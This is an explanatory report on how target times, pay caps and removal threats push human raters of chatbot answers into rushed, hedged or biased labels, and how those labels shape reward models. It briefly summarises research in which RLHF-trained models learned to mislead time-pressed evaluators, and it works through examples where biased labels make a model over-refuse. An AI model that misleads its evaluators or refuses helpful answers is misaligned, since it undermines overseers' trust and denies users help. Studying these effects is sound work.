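A target time is the time a platform allows or expects for a task. Some companies call it the average estimated time (AET). Depending on the platform, a rater who exceeds it may lose pay for the extra minutes, pay for the whole task, or the job.

Handshake AI, the AI training business of a job-search site, pays only up to a time cap on some projects. A rater who reaches the cap must still finish and submit the task to get any pay for it. The company says that caps reflect the average time for similar tasks, so anyone slower than average will probably reach them often. But Handshake AI's *Time tracking standards* forbid consistently hitting the cap, which they list as a way of padding hours, and the company can review the logs of raters who hit it repeatedly. A business that pays by the hour has good reason to check for padding, but careful reading can produce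 similar logs. Handshake AI also warns raters that rushed work often falls short of its quality standards.

When a task expires on the annotation platform Kayatasks, the company gives it to someone else and neither saves nor pays for the first annotator's work, according to its help page *What is an expired task?* The company says that clients want speed and that the limit stops people hoarding tasks. Prolific's *Why does my submission show as timed-out?* says that people who finish a study but submit it too late typically go unpaid, although the researcher can choose to pay them. The MultiPref researchers found their raters on Prolific.

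A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about tasks that expired unpaid after an hour. On another project, the worker had two hours to make an AI model fail, and was paid nothing if it didn't fail in time. Someone with ten minutes left has a strong reason to record a borderline reply as a failure, though the worker didn't describe doing this.

Mercor pays many contractors by the hour and requires them to run Insightful, a program that records working time and takes a few screenshots an hour. Under its *Time Tracking & Pay Policies*, Mercor pays for genuine recorded hours even if the work is poor, and a person must review any deduction. The policies do not list slowness as a reason to withhold pay. However, a contractor whose hours Mercor deducts should not expect to stay on the project, and Mercor may suspend people for the most serious violations, including padding hours. The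 written rules therefore protect a slow contractor's pay for past work better than their place on the project.

### Shrinking limits

In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey of 160 data workers, 69% had to meet target times. More than half of this group (at least 56 people, if everyone answered) said the times were often too short to do the task accurately. Over 60% skipped tasks or passed them to someone else for this reason at least once in a while, and 33% did so frequently every week. It isn't clear whether these last two figures cover all respondents or only those with target times. Like the survey's suspension figures, the figures don't measure how common the problem is among people who compare chatbot answers.

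Skipping a comparison can protect label quality, since nobody has to guess. But if slower readers skip the longest comparisons, which may be the ones that most need careful reading, faster readers will supply more of those labels.

Some survey participants connected target times to losing work. One contractor on GlobalLogic's projects for Google called the target "the almighty driver", especially during layoffs, and said workers couldn't tell whether they were ahead of or behind their colleagues. Another recalled a manager warning raters that they would lose their jobs if they didn't get their times down. A third did fact-checking all day with five minutes for each task. A Telus worker described having five paid minutes to check a video that might last three hours. At $14 an hour, that worker would earn $1.17 for a task that took ten minutes, or $7 for each hour worked.

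Bansal's Guardian article (2025) reports similar time pressure. About six months after one GlobalLogic rater joined, her time limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of roughly 500 words, sometimes more. She began to doubt the quality of her work. Sawyer, who had described the new rule on slurs, had dozens of tasks a day and ten minutes for each.

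Rebecca Jackson-Artis, who worked on a Google shopping search product, was first told that quality mattered more than quantity. Within days, team leaders were asking why a task had taken an hour. Two months later, by her account, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done" and not worry about what she was putting out. GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google gave much the same reply as it had about skipped prompts and, in the statement Bansal quotes, did not address the time limits.

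Such limits predate these reports. OSnews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans* quotes a Bloomberg investigation that found deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing a chatbot's answers, based on internal documents and interviews with six Google contract workers. Bansal reports that an Appen worker warned the US Congress in May 2023 that the pace of the work would make Google's Bard chatbot "faulty" and "dangerous". According to Bloomberg Law, the McKinney lawsuit against Scale AI, which the parties settled before trial, also alleged that workers got too little time to draft responses to questions about self-harm and violence.

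Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, gives the fullest account of Mercor's time targets. It is based on interviews with more than 30 workers in the industry. Nearly every Mercor worker he spoke to said that demands grew as projects went on, while the time allowed and the pay fell. Mercor removed those who couldn't keep up and recruited others.

Dzieza attributes the pressure to AI developers changing their requirements after a platform has estimated what a batch of data will cost. If the new instructions make each task take longer, the estimate is too low, so the platform cuts pay or tries to make people work faster. A shorter limit may therefore be unrelated to how long a careful judgement takes. Mercor's spokesperson told Dzieza that projects can extend, pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from workers expecting a full-time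 job. This reply explains why contractors can lose work suddenly but not how Mercor chooses its target times.

### Work that the tracker misses

One of Dzieza's interviewees, whom he calls Chris, turned to Mercor after losing television work. Insightful tracked his time to the second and asked whether he had been working if he went a few minutes without typing. This is a poor test of whether someone is comparing long answers, because most of that work is reading. Chris sometimes saw colleagues post that they had gone over the target time on a difficult task, and by the next day they were no longer on the project.

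Chris began switching the tracker off while he read instructions. When he reached the target time, he turned it off again and finished the task unpaid. He was breaking Mercor's rule that contractors record all their work in Insightful so that he would look fast enough to keep the job.

The hidden minutes make the platform's records wrong. Suppose five raters do the same kind of task, and anyone who needs longer than the target records exactly the target. The platform then uses the average recorded time as its next target:

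| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes actually worked | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 35 |
| Recorded under a 30-minute target | 20 | 25 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Recorded under a 27-minute target | 20 | 25 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 25.2 |

The next target would be about 25 minutes, even though nobody has become any faster. Repeating the process would push the target towards the fastest rater's 20 minutes. The target could fall even if raters recorded their times honestly. If the platform removed raters 4 and 5 for going over 30 minutes, the remaining three would average 25.

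This case is invented, and no published evidence shows that a platform has shortened a limit because raters hid their time. But Handshake AI bases its caps on past tasks, and its software lets raters edit the recorded time before submitting. Even a platform that cuts limits only to save money could wrongly conclude from records like these that its raters were coping.

Hidden time also makes speed a less useful sign of quality. Rater 5 in the table appears to have spent half as long as they really did. A manager looking for careless work might suspect them of rushing, even though they spent the most time on the task and their label might be very good. Chris's unpaid minutes distorted the time records but gave him longer to do the task properly.

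The other worker's response was worse for the data. She was a retail expert who wrote requests for business dashboards that AI models would fail to produce. Her target fell from eight hours a task to five, then to three and a half. She turned off Insightful, gave her prompt to Copilot and ChatGPT, and asked them how to change it so that they couldn't answer it. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded AI-generated, and told it to make the result sound more human if it did.

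She was writing prompts rather than comparing answers, so her case doesn't show a chatbot choosing a preference label. A rater short of time could similarly paste both cover letters into a chatbot and ask which is better. The label would then be recorded as human, with little or no human judgement behind it. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven earlier studies as evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on outside tools. Its own experiment builds on that finding. It gave 20 people one hour and another 20 four hours to make web applications with any AI tools they liked.

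### What a hurried rater leaves out

At 250 words a minute, the rater in Bansal's article would need four minutes to read two 500-word responses. A 30-minute limit would then leave 26 minutes for checking facts and deciding, a 15-minute limit would leave 11, and a five-minute limit would leave one. Halving the limit from 30 minutes to 15 would therefore cut the time left after reading by more than half.

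Some people also take longer than five minutes when researchers only record their pace. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, to compare two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. This average excludes unusually long times, to reduce the influence of breaks. When annotators also marked good and bad passages, the average rose only 9%, to 455 seconds, so they probably spent most of the time reading and thinking about the answers.

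But speed alone doesn't prove carelessness. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each rated 60 pairs of 450-word stories on six qualities. The median time was 5.2 minutes a pair, but the fastest person's median was only 108 seconds, which would require reading at least about 500 words a minute. Leaving this person out changed the results about as much as leaving out some of the much slower raters. However, judging fiction rarely requires looking anything up, so a fast reader who judges stories well can still miss a factual error such as an invented certificate.

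There seem to be no experiments that give some raters less time than others to compare the same chatbot answers. The closest studies show which shortcuts people use when a comparison is demanding.

Annotators in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) had to understand code, compare long answers and judge them on seven qualities from another person's point of view. Several admitted in interviews that they had skimmed the longest answers and relied on rules of thumb. Pairs of annotators agreed about 94% of the time on ordinary prompts but only 40% of the time on longer, personalised ones. The samples were small and the results varied widely between pairs. The personalised prompts also asked people to imagine someone else's needs, so length can't explain the whole drop.

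*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared crowdworkers' error reports with those of experts, using answers that models had been told to write more or less assertively. Crowdworkers trusted the assertive answers more and missed more of the factual errors and inconsistencies in them. A tight time limit should make this problem worse, because raters notice tone in seconds but may need minutes to check a false claim. This is an inference, since the experiment didn't vary the time limit. The same reasoning applies to neat headings, bullet points and length, which raters can also see at a glance.

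In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators a limited time, such as three to ten minutes, to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks but were better at convincing the evaluators. The rate at which evaluators approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a question-answering task and 18.3% on a programming task. A few minutes were often not enough to catch a persuasive error, but the study reports only time-limited judgements, so it can't show how many of these mistakes a longer limit would have prevented.

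In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants judged pathology cases with AI advice, both with and without time pressure. Under pressure, a measure of their reliance on the advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.017). Participants with more clinical experience relied on the advice less. The effect of time pressure was modest, and most raters comparing two answers have no official advice to follow, so the result would be much more relevant if a platform showed them an AI system's suggested choice.

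Deadlines may also increase the influence of whichever answer the rater reads first. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reviews two studies in which time pressure may have made people stick to an AI recommendation shown at the start, or to their own first decision when the recommendation came later. Similarly, a hurried rater might decide after reading answer A and only skim answer B. Randomising the order could stop this from always favouring the same position, but some labels would still depend on the order.

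Haste can change how people apply written rules. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Flanagan and colleagues, who asked people to decide whether someone had broken a rule. People who had to answer within four seconds relied less on the rule's wording than people who had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Rating guidelines are also written rules, so a hurried rater may go by a general sense of their purpose and miss an exception in the text. Four seconds is far shorter than any limit the raters described, so the difference could be much smaller in their work.

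### When a limit does no harm

In some research on search engines, workers judge whether a document is relevant to a search. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) cites a finding that limiting their time can improve these judgements, which gives some reason to doubt that more time is always better. It also cites evidence that asking workers to justify their choices can help.

*Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) examined workers linking words to database entries, such as "American" to the entry for the United States. Workers who took longer did better on some items, worse on others, and about the same on others still. People may take longer because they are checking carefully or because they are confused, so these comparisons can't show how the same person would have done with more time.

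Very fast work is a better warning sign than slow work. In *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments* (2016), workers who judged 30 documents in under 500 seconds, or less than 17 seconds each on average, were right less than 80% of the time. Among workers who took longer, time alone was not enough to tell good workers from bad. A minimum time can therefore help a platform catch people who click at random, but this result doesn't support a strict maximum.

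Relevance is also easier to judge quickly than the quality of an answer. *Hear Me Out* (2023) cites a study in which reading time rose only from about 10 seconds for 100 words to 25 seconds for 1,000, which is too little time to read 1,000 words properly. Skimming may be enough to tell whether a page is about mortgages, but not to catch a wrong interest rate in the ninth paragraph. A short limit is therefore most likely to be harmless when the difference between two answers is easy to notice when skimming.

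### Rushing for money or to keep the job

Raters may hurry even without a threat of removal. If a comparison pays $3 and takes 12 minutes, the rater earns $15 an hour. Finishing in six minutes doubles that to $30, so the rater has a reason to hurry on every task, no matter how generous the time limit is.

Hourly pay doesn't always remove the motive to work fast. Dzieza describes Mercor contractors dropping what they were doing when new tasks appeared and working as fast as they could while a bar showed how few remained. A slow worker might get fewer tasks before they ran out, and so fewer paid hours.

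A rater who only wants to avoid removal has to meet the time target but has no reason to beat it. Suppose the target is ten minutes. If a comparison needs six minutes of careful work, the rater can take all six. If it needs 15, they must skip it, leave five minutes unreported or stop checking early. Fear of missing the target would then mostly harm work on long and difficult comparisons, while the wish to earn more could affect easy ones too.

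The two motives are harder to tell apart when raters don't know what speed is safe. The contractor who couldn't tell whether they were ahead of their colleagues had reason to keep going faster even after meeting the target. Time records wouldn't separate the motives either, because a cluster of tasks logged at just under ten minutes could come from raters who cut their checks short or from raters like Chris who turned off the clock and kept working.

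Who grades the work can also change workers' pace. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), paid workers wrote captions for either a human evaluator or ChatGPT to grade. Those graded by ChatGPT took 85 seconds and wrote 251 characters on average, compared with 94 seconds and 229 characters for those graded by a human. If a platform replaced its human reviewers with an AI grader, its raters might speed up for that reason alone.

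Fear can also slow people down. Participants in *Raising the Stakes* (2025) took longer over their decisions when more was at stake. They also deferred more to an AI system's wrong advice, although this was only a trend. A rater who is afraid of losing the account might therefore spend extra minutes trying to predict what the reviewer wants. With a strict target time, that would leave less time to check the certificate.

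## What reaches the reward model?

A rater who runs out of time may pick one of the two cover letters at random. Random picks favour neither letter, so they partly cancel out when a reward model learns from thousands of comparisons. But a rater who fears the reviewer may pick the polished letter every time. Those picks don't cancel out, and the reward model learns from them as it would from a real preference.

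Nobody has measured how many labels change because annotators fear removal. It is easier to work out what happens to such labels in training, using arithmetic with assumed percentages and experiments in which researchers deliberately corrupted labels.

### Labels chosen at random

Suppose 80% of attentive raters prefer answer A, but 30% of labels are coin flips from raters who are rushing or have no opinion. Liu and colleagues describe such a rater in one version of their model, as someone who labels attentively on some tasks and at random on others. Coin flips choose A half the time, so A's share of the labels is

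0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.71

The Bradley-Terry model converts a share p into a gap between the two answers' scores, equal to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A share of 80% gives a gap of 1.39, and 71% gives 0.90. At 71%, the reward model still ranks A above B, but the gap is about a third smaller.

More labels make this estimate more precise but don't restore the lost third. With 100 labels, A's share will typically be within about five percentage points of 71%, and with 10,000, within half a point. Developers rarely collect that many labels on one pair. Most of the averaging happens across similar pairs, as the reward model learns, for example, that raters tend to prefer letters without invented qualifications.

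A keeps its lead unless every label is a coin flip. But random errors can favour one kind of answer if they fall mostly on one kind of question. Suppose attentive raters prefer a truthful letter to a false one 80% of the time when the style is equal, and a polished letter to a stiff one 80% of the time when the facts are equal. Each advantage is worth 1.39 points. If the reward model adds them up, a stiff truthful letter and a polished false one get the same score.

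Now suppose short time limits turn 60% of the labels about facts into coin flips, while labels about style, which raters can judge in seconds, stay accurate. Truthfulness is then worth only 0.49 points. The polished false letter wins by 0.90 points, and the reward model predicts that 71% of raters would choose it, even though no rater set out to favour false claims.

### Experiments with spoiled labels

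*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured how much random label errors harm reward models, using 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness data. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to half of the pairs, trained reward models on the results, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels. Because a coin flip reverses a label only half the time, labeling 30% of pairs by coin flip is equivalent to swapping 15% of them.

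Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between a small reward model's scores for chosen and rejected answers. For a model more than 20 times larger, it took 33%. Accuracy, the share of test pairs that the reward model ranked in the same order as the raters, changed much less. It fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, and the small model's accuracy was still above 61% with 30% swapped. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the problem.

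Wu also had a chatbot write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the reward models to pick the best ones. As the share of swapped labels rose, the picks beat a random choice by less, and at 50% they were no better than one. Even so, the reward model trained on 50% swaps gave its own picks higher scores the more answers it had to choose from. Wu judged the picks with the reward model trained on the original labels, so this test would not reveal any bias already in those labels.

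The random swaps also made the reward models favour longer answers more strongly. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels swapped. When labels carry less information about quality, the reward model apparently relies more on features that are easy to detect.

When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps, the reward signal stayed largely intact, but swapping the 30% with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. Raters are most likely to guess, or defer to a reviewer, on close pairs. However, Wu reversed all of these close pairs, while a rater who guesses gets about half of them right, so guessing should do less damage.

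Wu's experiment with 50 people from Prolific suggests that many preferences are weak. Each person compared 20 pairs of answers. For four of those pairs, the page asking them to explain their choice showed the answer they had rejected. Participants failed to object in 91% of these 200 cases, and some wrote reasons that fitted only the rejected answer. This suggests that a sensible written explanation is weak evidence of a firm preference. The 91% isn't an error rate for labels, because participants made their choices before the answers were switched.

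Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, spoiled graded labels from HelpSteer2 in two ways. They replaced some with grades drawn at random, and in separate runs they moved labels one step up or down the scale with equal probability. The resulting reward models got these average scores on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model ranks the better answer higher:

| Share of labels changed | Random grade | One step up or down |
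| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 82.8% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 82.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 84.6% |

Replacing labels with random grades did surprisingly little harm to the reward model until every label was replaced. Moving labels by one step did little harm even when every label was moved. Afsharrad and colleagues call these one-step moves "systematic" and use them to represent raters who consistently overstate or understate their preferences. But each move was equally likely to go either way, so the errors had no common direction. The experiment didn't test what happens when all raters hedge, which would move their labels towards the middle.

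Studies in this area usually use random errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes reversing the labels on a fixed share of randomly selected pairs as a standard protocol, and *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) tests reversal rates of 20% and 40%. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), disagreement in real preference data is higher on complex or ambiguous prompts. Uniform random errors don't reproduce this clustering or any errors that raters make in the same direction.

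### Errors that lean the same way

Suppose 45% of raters would honestly prefer a refusal to a helpful answer, and 15% of labels choose the refusal regardless because raters think it is safer. The refusal's share is

0.85 × 0.45 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.53

The reward model now scores the refusal higher, although most raters prefer the answer. If the same 15% of labels had been coin flips, the refusal would have received 46% of the labels, and the answer would still have scored higher.

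More labels only make the wrong result look more certain. With 100 labels, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so a developer would probably treat 53% as too close to call. With 10,000 labels, it is about one point, and the developer would confidently conclude that raters prefer the refusal.

If p is the honest share for the refusal, the order reverses once the share of labels that choose it regardless is above

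(0.5 − p)/(1 − p)

If 45% of raters honestly preferred the refusal (p = 0.45), shared bias would have to affect 9% of labels to change the result. If 20% did, it would have to affect 37.5%. Shared bias is therefore most likely to change the result on close questions, where raters also have the most reason to guess what a reviewer wants.

*ABC-Align* (2026) simulates errors of this kind. Each simulated answer has 20 features, and a formula calculates its true quality from them. A biased labeller uses the same formula with an extra push in one direction, and a stronger push makes more of its labels disagree with the truth. This resembles a group of raters who share a belief about what reviewers like more closely than randomly swapping labels does, though both the answers and the labeller are artificial.

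*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested how real reward models respond to superficial features of an answer and found that their preferences conflicted with those of the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The study traced these biases to patterns in the training data and concluded that standard training can magnify them. It didn't link those patterns to raters' fear of losing work.

### Could strain change what raters prefer?

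Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress could also produce shared bias. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no experimental results yet. Raters might carry strain from safety labelling into comparison work, or see distressing prompts about abuse or self-harm while comparing answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling.

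Their basic formula for the share of labels that favour an answer is

observed share = p + fδ

where p is the share without strain, f is the fraction of labels made under strain, and δ is the change that strain causes. If 20% of labels come from strained raters and strain adds 15 percentage points, the overall share rises by three points, for example from 50% to 53%. The gap between the two answers' rewards then rises from zero to 0.12.

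Averaging doesn't remove this shift, even if the raters judge independently. If raters who work in similar conditions also make similar errors, the developer has less evidence than the same number of independent raters would provide. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. If each rater supplies one label, the developer can estimate the average only about as precisely as with 48 independent raters.

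Training the chatbot can then enlarge a small shift in reward. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its starting behaviour. If λ is the strength of this penalty and training reaches its theoretical optimum, changing the reward gap between two answers by Δr multiplies the odds of one over the other by exp(Δr/λ).

For the refusal example, assume λ is 0.1 and the chatbot starts equally likely to refuse or to give the helpful answer. Honest labels would lead it to refuse 12% of the time, and the biased labels 79%. An eight-point change in the labels would become a 67-point change in behaviour. Real chatbots choose among many possible answers and may stop well short of the optimum, so the actual change could be much smaller.

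Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained raters will prefer answers that acknowledge the user's feelings immediately, validate them unconditionally and delay practical advice. This preference should grow as raters see more distressing content. Chatbots trained on the labels should answer this way mainly on prompts about distress or loneliness, and much less on factual questions.

They also expect these chatbots to offer more support and fewer refusals on ambiguous safety prompts, such as a message that mentions suicidal thoughts. Fear of a low score might instead lead raters to favour refusals. If both effects were real, they could partly cancel out, so an unchanged refusal rate wouldn't show that working conditions had no influence.

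The planned pilot would give 200 prompts to three versions of Tulu 3, an open model, saved at successive stages of training. It would measure features such as how early each reply validates the user. The pilot could show whether these measurements work, but not that strain caused any difference. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3, so the pilot wouldn't directly test the effect of human raters' working conditions.

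To test the cause, researchers would need data that companies usually keep private, including who made each label, what that person had seen before, how long they had been working and when they took breaks. Studying fear of removal would also require the rater's quality score at the time and the rule for calculating it.

### What training does with a tie

The effect of a hedged label depends on how the developer handles ties and weak preferences. Wang and colleagues left ties out when they trained their reward models. Some developers also discard weak preferences. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Meta's Llama 3 used only pairs labelled "better" or "significantly better" in one stage of training. A hedged label of "slightly better" would have had no influence on that stage.

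Another option is to count a tie as half a win for each answer. *CoArena* (2026), which describes a system for rating AI agents, calls this the standard approximation. CoArena also treats "both unacceptable" as a tie in its ratings, because that vote expresses no preference between the two agents.

A developer can also extend the Bradley-Terry formula to predict ties. The Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that a rater can't perceive a small difference and so declares a tie. If d is the gap between the answers' scores, its probabilities are

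P(A wins) = 1/(1 + ν exp(−d))

P(B wins) = 1/(1 + ν exp(d))

and a tie takes up the remaining probability. When ν is 1, there are no ties and the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Higher values make ties more common. The Davidson model, from 1970, has a similar parameter but keeps the ratio of A's wins to B's wins at exp(d), however many ties there are.

Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer A and 30 prefer B, which gives a gap of 0.85. Then half of each side hedges, leaving 35 labels for A, 15 for B and 50 ties. Alternatively, only A's supporters hedge, leaving 20 for A, 30 for B and 50 ties. Fitting each method to this one pair gives these gaps:

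| Treatment of ties | Both sides hedge | Only A's supporters hedge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop them | 0.85 | −0.41 |
| Count half a win each | 0.41 | −0.20 |
| Davidson model | 0.85 | −0.41 |
| Rao-Kupper model | 0.56 | −0.27 |

When both sides hedge equally, dropping the ties preserves the original gap, but the developer loses half the labels. Counting ties as half wins shrinks the gap because it treats every hedge as evidence that the answers are equal. When only A's supporters hedge, every method ranks B higher, because a tie doesn't show which way the rater was leaning.

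These figures come from fitting ν in the Davidson and Rao-Kupper models to this pair alone. A developer would normally use one value for the whole dataset. A pair with unusually many hedged labels would then look closer than it is, even under the Davidson model.

Some rating scales don't offer a tie. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) shows that if raters choose at random when they would have recorded a tie, the effect is the same as counting each tie as half a win. In the Rao-Kupper model with ν = 3, where equally good answers tie half the time, a true reward gap of 1 would look like 0.77. If undecided raters instead all chose the answer they expected a reviewer to like, their labels would share a bias.

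Chen and colleagues tested how ties affect direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. For each sentence in a translation task, a model wrote 32 translations and an automatic measure scored them. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, made the trained model worse, but adding them to versions of DPO based on the Rao-Kupper or Davidson model did not.

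In that experiment, an automatic measure selected the ties because the translations were similar in quality. But a rater who is afraid to choose may record a tie between very different answers. A formula that models ties would then push the two answers' scores together, and the chatbot could learn to ignore a difference that the rater noticed.

Even when raters don't fear removal, a tie can be misleading evidence that two models are equally strong. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of public votes from Chatbot Arena, in which 30% to 40% of the results were ties. Ties were about 37% more likely on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, but they had little to do with how closely matched the two models were overall. Ignoring ties when updating the models' ratings improved predictions of later votes by about 0.5%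 to 3%, depending on the rating system. Misleading ties are a bigger problem for ranking models than for training a reward model, since two correct answers to an easy question may be equally good.

The effect of hedging with a weak preference depends on how the developer processes the labels. If every label is reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", a doubtful "slightly better" counts as much as a confident "much better". Afsharrad and colleagues describe several methods that keep the strength of the preference. One multiplies the training penalty by 3 for the strongest preference, 2 for the middle one and 1 for the weakest, so a rater who chooses the weakest instead of the strongest reduces the label's weight by two-thirds. Another treats "significantly better" as a 95% probability that the chosen answer is better and "slightly better" as 75%. Hedging from the first to the second lowers the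 target gap between the two answers' reward scores from 2.94 to 1.10.

### Who stays in the pool

A quality score can change the data even if nobody changes how they label, because it affects which raters stay. Suppose 80 raters match the answer key 90% of the time, 20 match it 75% of the time, and the platform removes anyone who gets fewer than 16 of 20 golden questions right. About 96% of the first group pass, compared with 41% of the second. That leaves roughly 77 raters from the first group and 8 from the second, so the low-matching raters fall from 20% of the pool to about 10%. After a second review, they make up less than 5%.

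Agreement among the raters also rises. If each question has two possible answers and raters deviate from the answer key independently of one another, two randomly chosen raters agree 77% of the time before the first review, 80% after it and 81% after the second.

These figures would be the same if the key were wrong. Suppose its author preferred polished letters, and the 20 raters matched the key less often because they checked certificates. The platform would remove more than half of the people most likely to catch a false claim, and its agreement figures would improve.

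Wang and colleagues attribute their high agreement partly to strict recruitment and the removal of underperforming raters. Those steps may have produced better data, but the agreement figure alone can't show that.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that testing the reward model on labels set aside from training won't reveal the raters' bias if the same affected raters supply those labels. In the refusal example, a reward model that wrongly scored the refusal higher would match 53% of the test labels, while one that had learned the honest order would match only 47%.

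### What weakens these effects

Human comparisons are only part of the training data, so their errors may matter less than these calculations suggest. Suppose AI models supply three-quarters of the labels in the refusal example and, like honest raters, choose the refusal 45% of the time. The refusal's share of all labels then falls to 47%, and the helpful answer has the majority again. But AI judges may favour refusals more than people do, as Pasch found. If they chose the refusal 55% of the time, its share of all labels would be 55%.

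AI labels can contain other errors. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset that GPT-4 labelled. When researchers corrected the ratings, the preferred answer changed in nearly half of the examples. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that an AI judge could pass its biases to the model it helps train, and those biases could continue from model to model without any human rater.

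Filtering helps more with random noise than with shared bias. Suppose five raters label each pair and the developer keeps the majority's choice. This strengthens whichever side is ahead, even if it leads only because raters were afraid. In the coin-flip example, A wins 85% of these votes, compared with 80% from single attentive raters. In the refusal example, filtering raises the refusal's share from 53% to 56%. Without the shared bias, filtering would have lowered that share from 45% to 41%.

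For some tasks, developers can avoid preference labels by using software to check the model's answers, such as whether a maths answer is correct, and basing rewards on the results. The last stage of Tulu 3's training used such rewards, but it still had an indirect link to preferences because its developers built the value model, which estimates future reward during training, from a reward model trained on preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that later stages could weaken or override an earlier bias, but how much of it would survive is unknown.

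Automatic checks also don't cover everything developers want. Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, because software can't easily verify its creativity, pace and plot. They noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, despite having access to the strongest AI models.

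## Do scores and removals also improve the data?

If a platform checked nobody's work, it would pay as much for a random click as for a careful choice between the two cover letters. Some people would click at random, and others would paste both letters into a chatbot. Any harm that scores may do to honest judgement has to be weighed against the bad labels they keep out.

Checks are good at catching people who make no effort. In a review of 20 golden questions with two possible answers each and a pass mark of 16, someone who flips a coin passes only about one time in 170. A careful rater who matches the key 85% of the time fails 17% of these reviews, as calculated earlier. It is much less clear that checks can rank raters who are all trying, or that the threat of removal makes anyone try harder.

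### Spam and AI-written work

Weak checks seem to have let spam into a Scale AI programme that trained Google's AI. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises an investigation by Inc. magazine, which obtained internal documents about the programme. The programme was supposed to use experts, but between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded it with what the documents called spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT. Former contractors said many spammers still got paid, and some of those who lost their accounts came back by hiding their location. One former manager recalled the company adding 800 spammers to a single team.

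A Scale AI spokesperson said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company removed spam before anything reached customers. The documents describe what contributors submitted, so they don't show how much of the spam Google received. Much of the spam was written work rather than comparisons.

Some countermeasures were crude. Staff received memos instructing them to refuse or remove contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela, so honest raters would have lost work too. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that public spreadsheets listed contractors' email addresses beside labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". So at least some of the scoring was meant to distinguish cheats from people who did poor work.

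Chatbots have made cheating easier. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of the Mechanical Turk workers they hired to summarise research abstracts had used a language model. That was a small writing task early in the spread of chatbots, so the figure is a poor guide to how many raters use AI now.

More recent reporting shows that workers still use AI to do their tasks and that some are fired for it. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects. One said that using AI was "pretty much the one thing" that gets people removed quickly, and that reviewers had caught many people in a group of thousands. Another admitted using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said it immediately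 removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. Unlike most of the suspensions described earlier, these removals had a stated reason that concerned the work itself.

To spot AI use, reviewers look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Scale AI had advised its supervisors to use an AI-detection tool, but the instructions Cox saw forbid such tools as unreliable. They tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern instead and not to explain their suspicions, even though some suspects will be honest. For example, if 100 of 1,000 raters used AI, and reviewers caught 80 of them but wrongly flagged 5% of the other 900, they would flag 125 people, including 45 honest ones.

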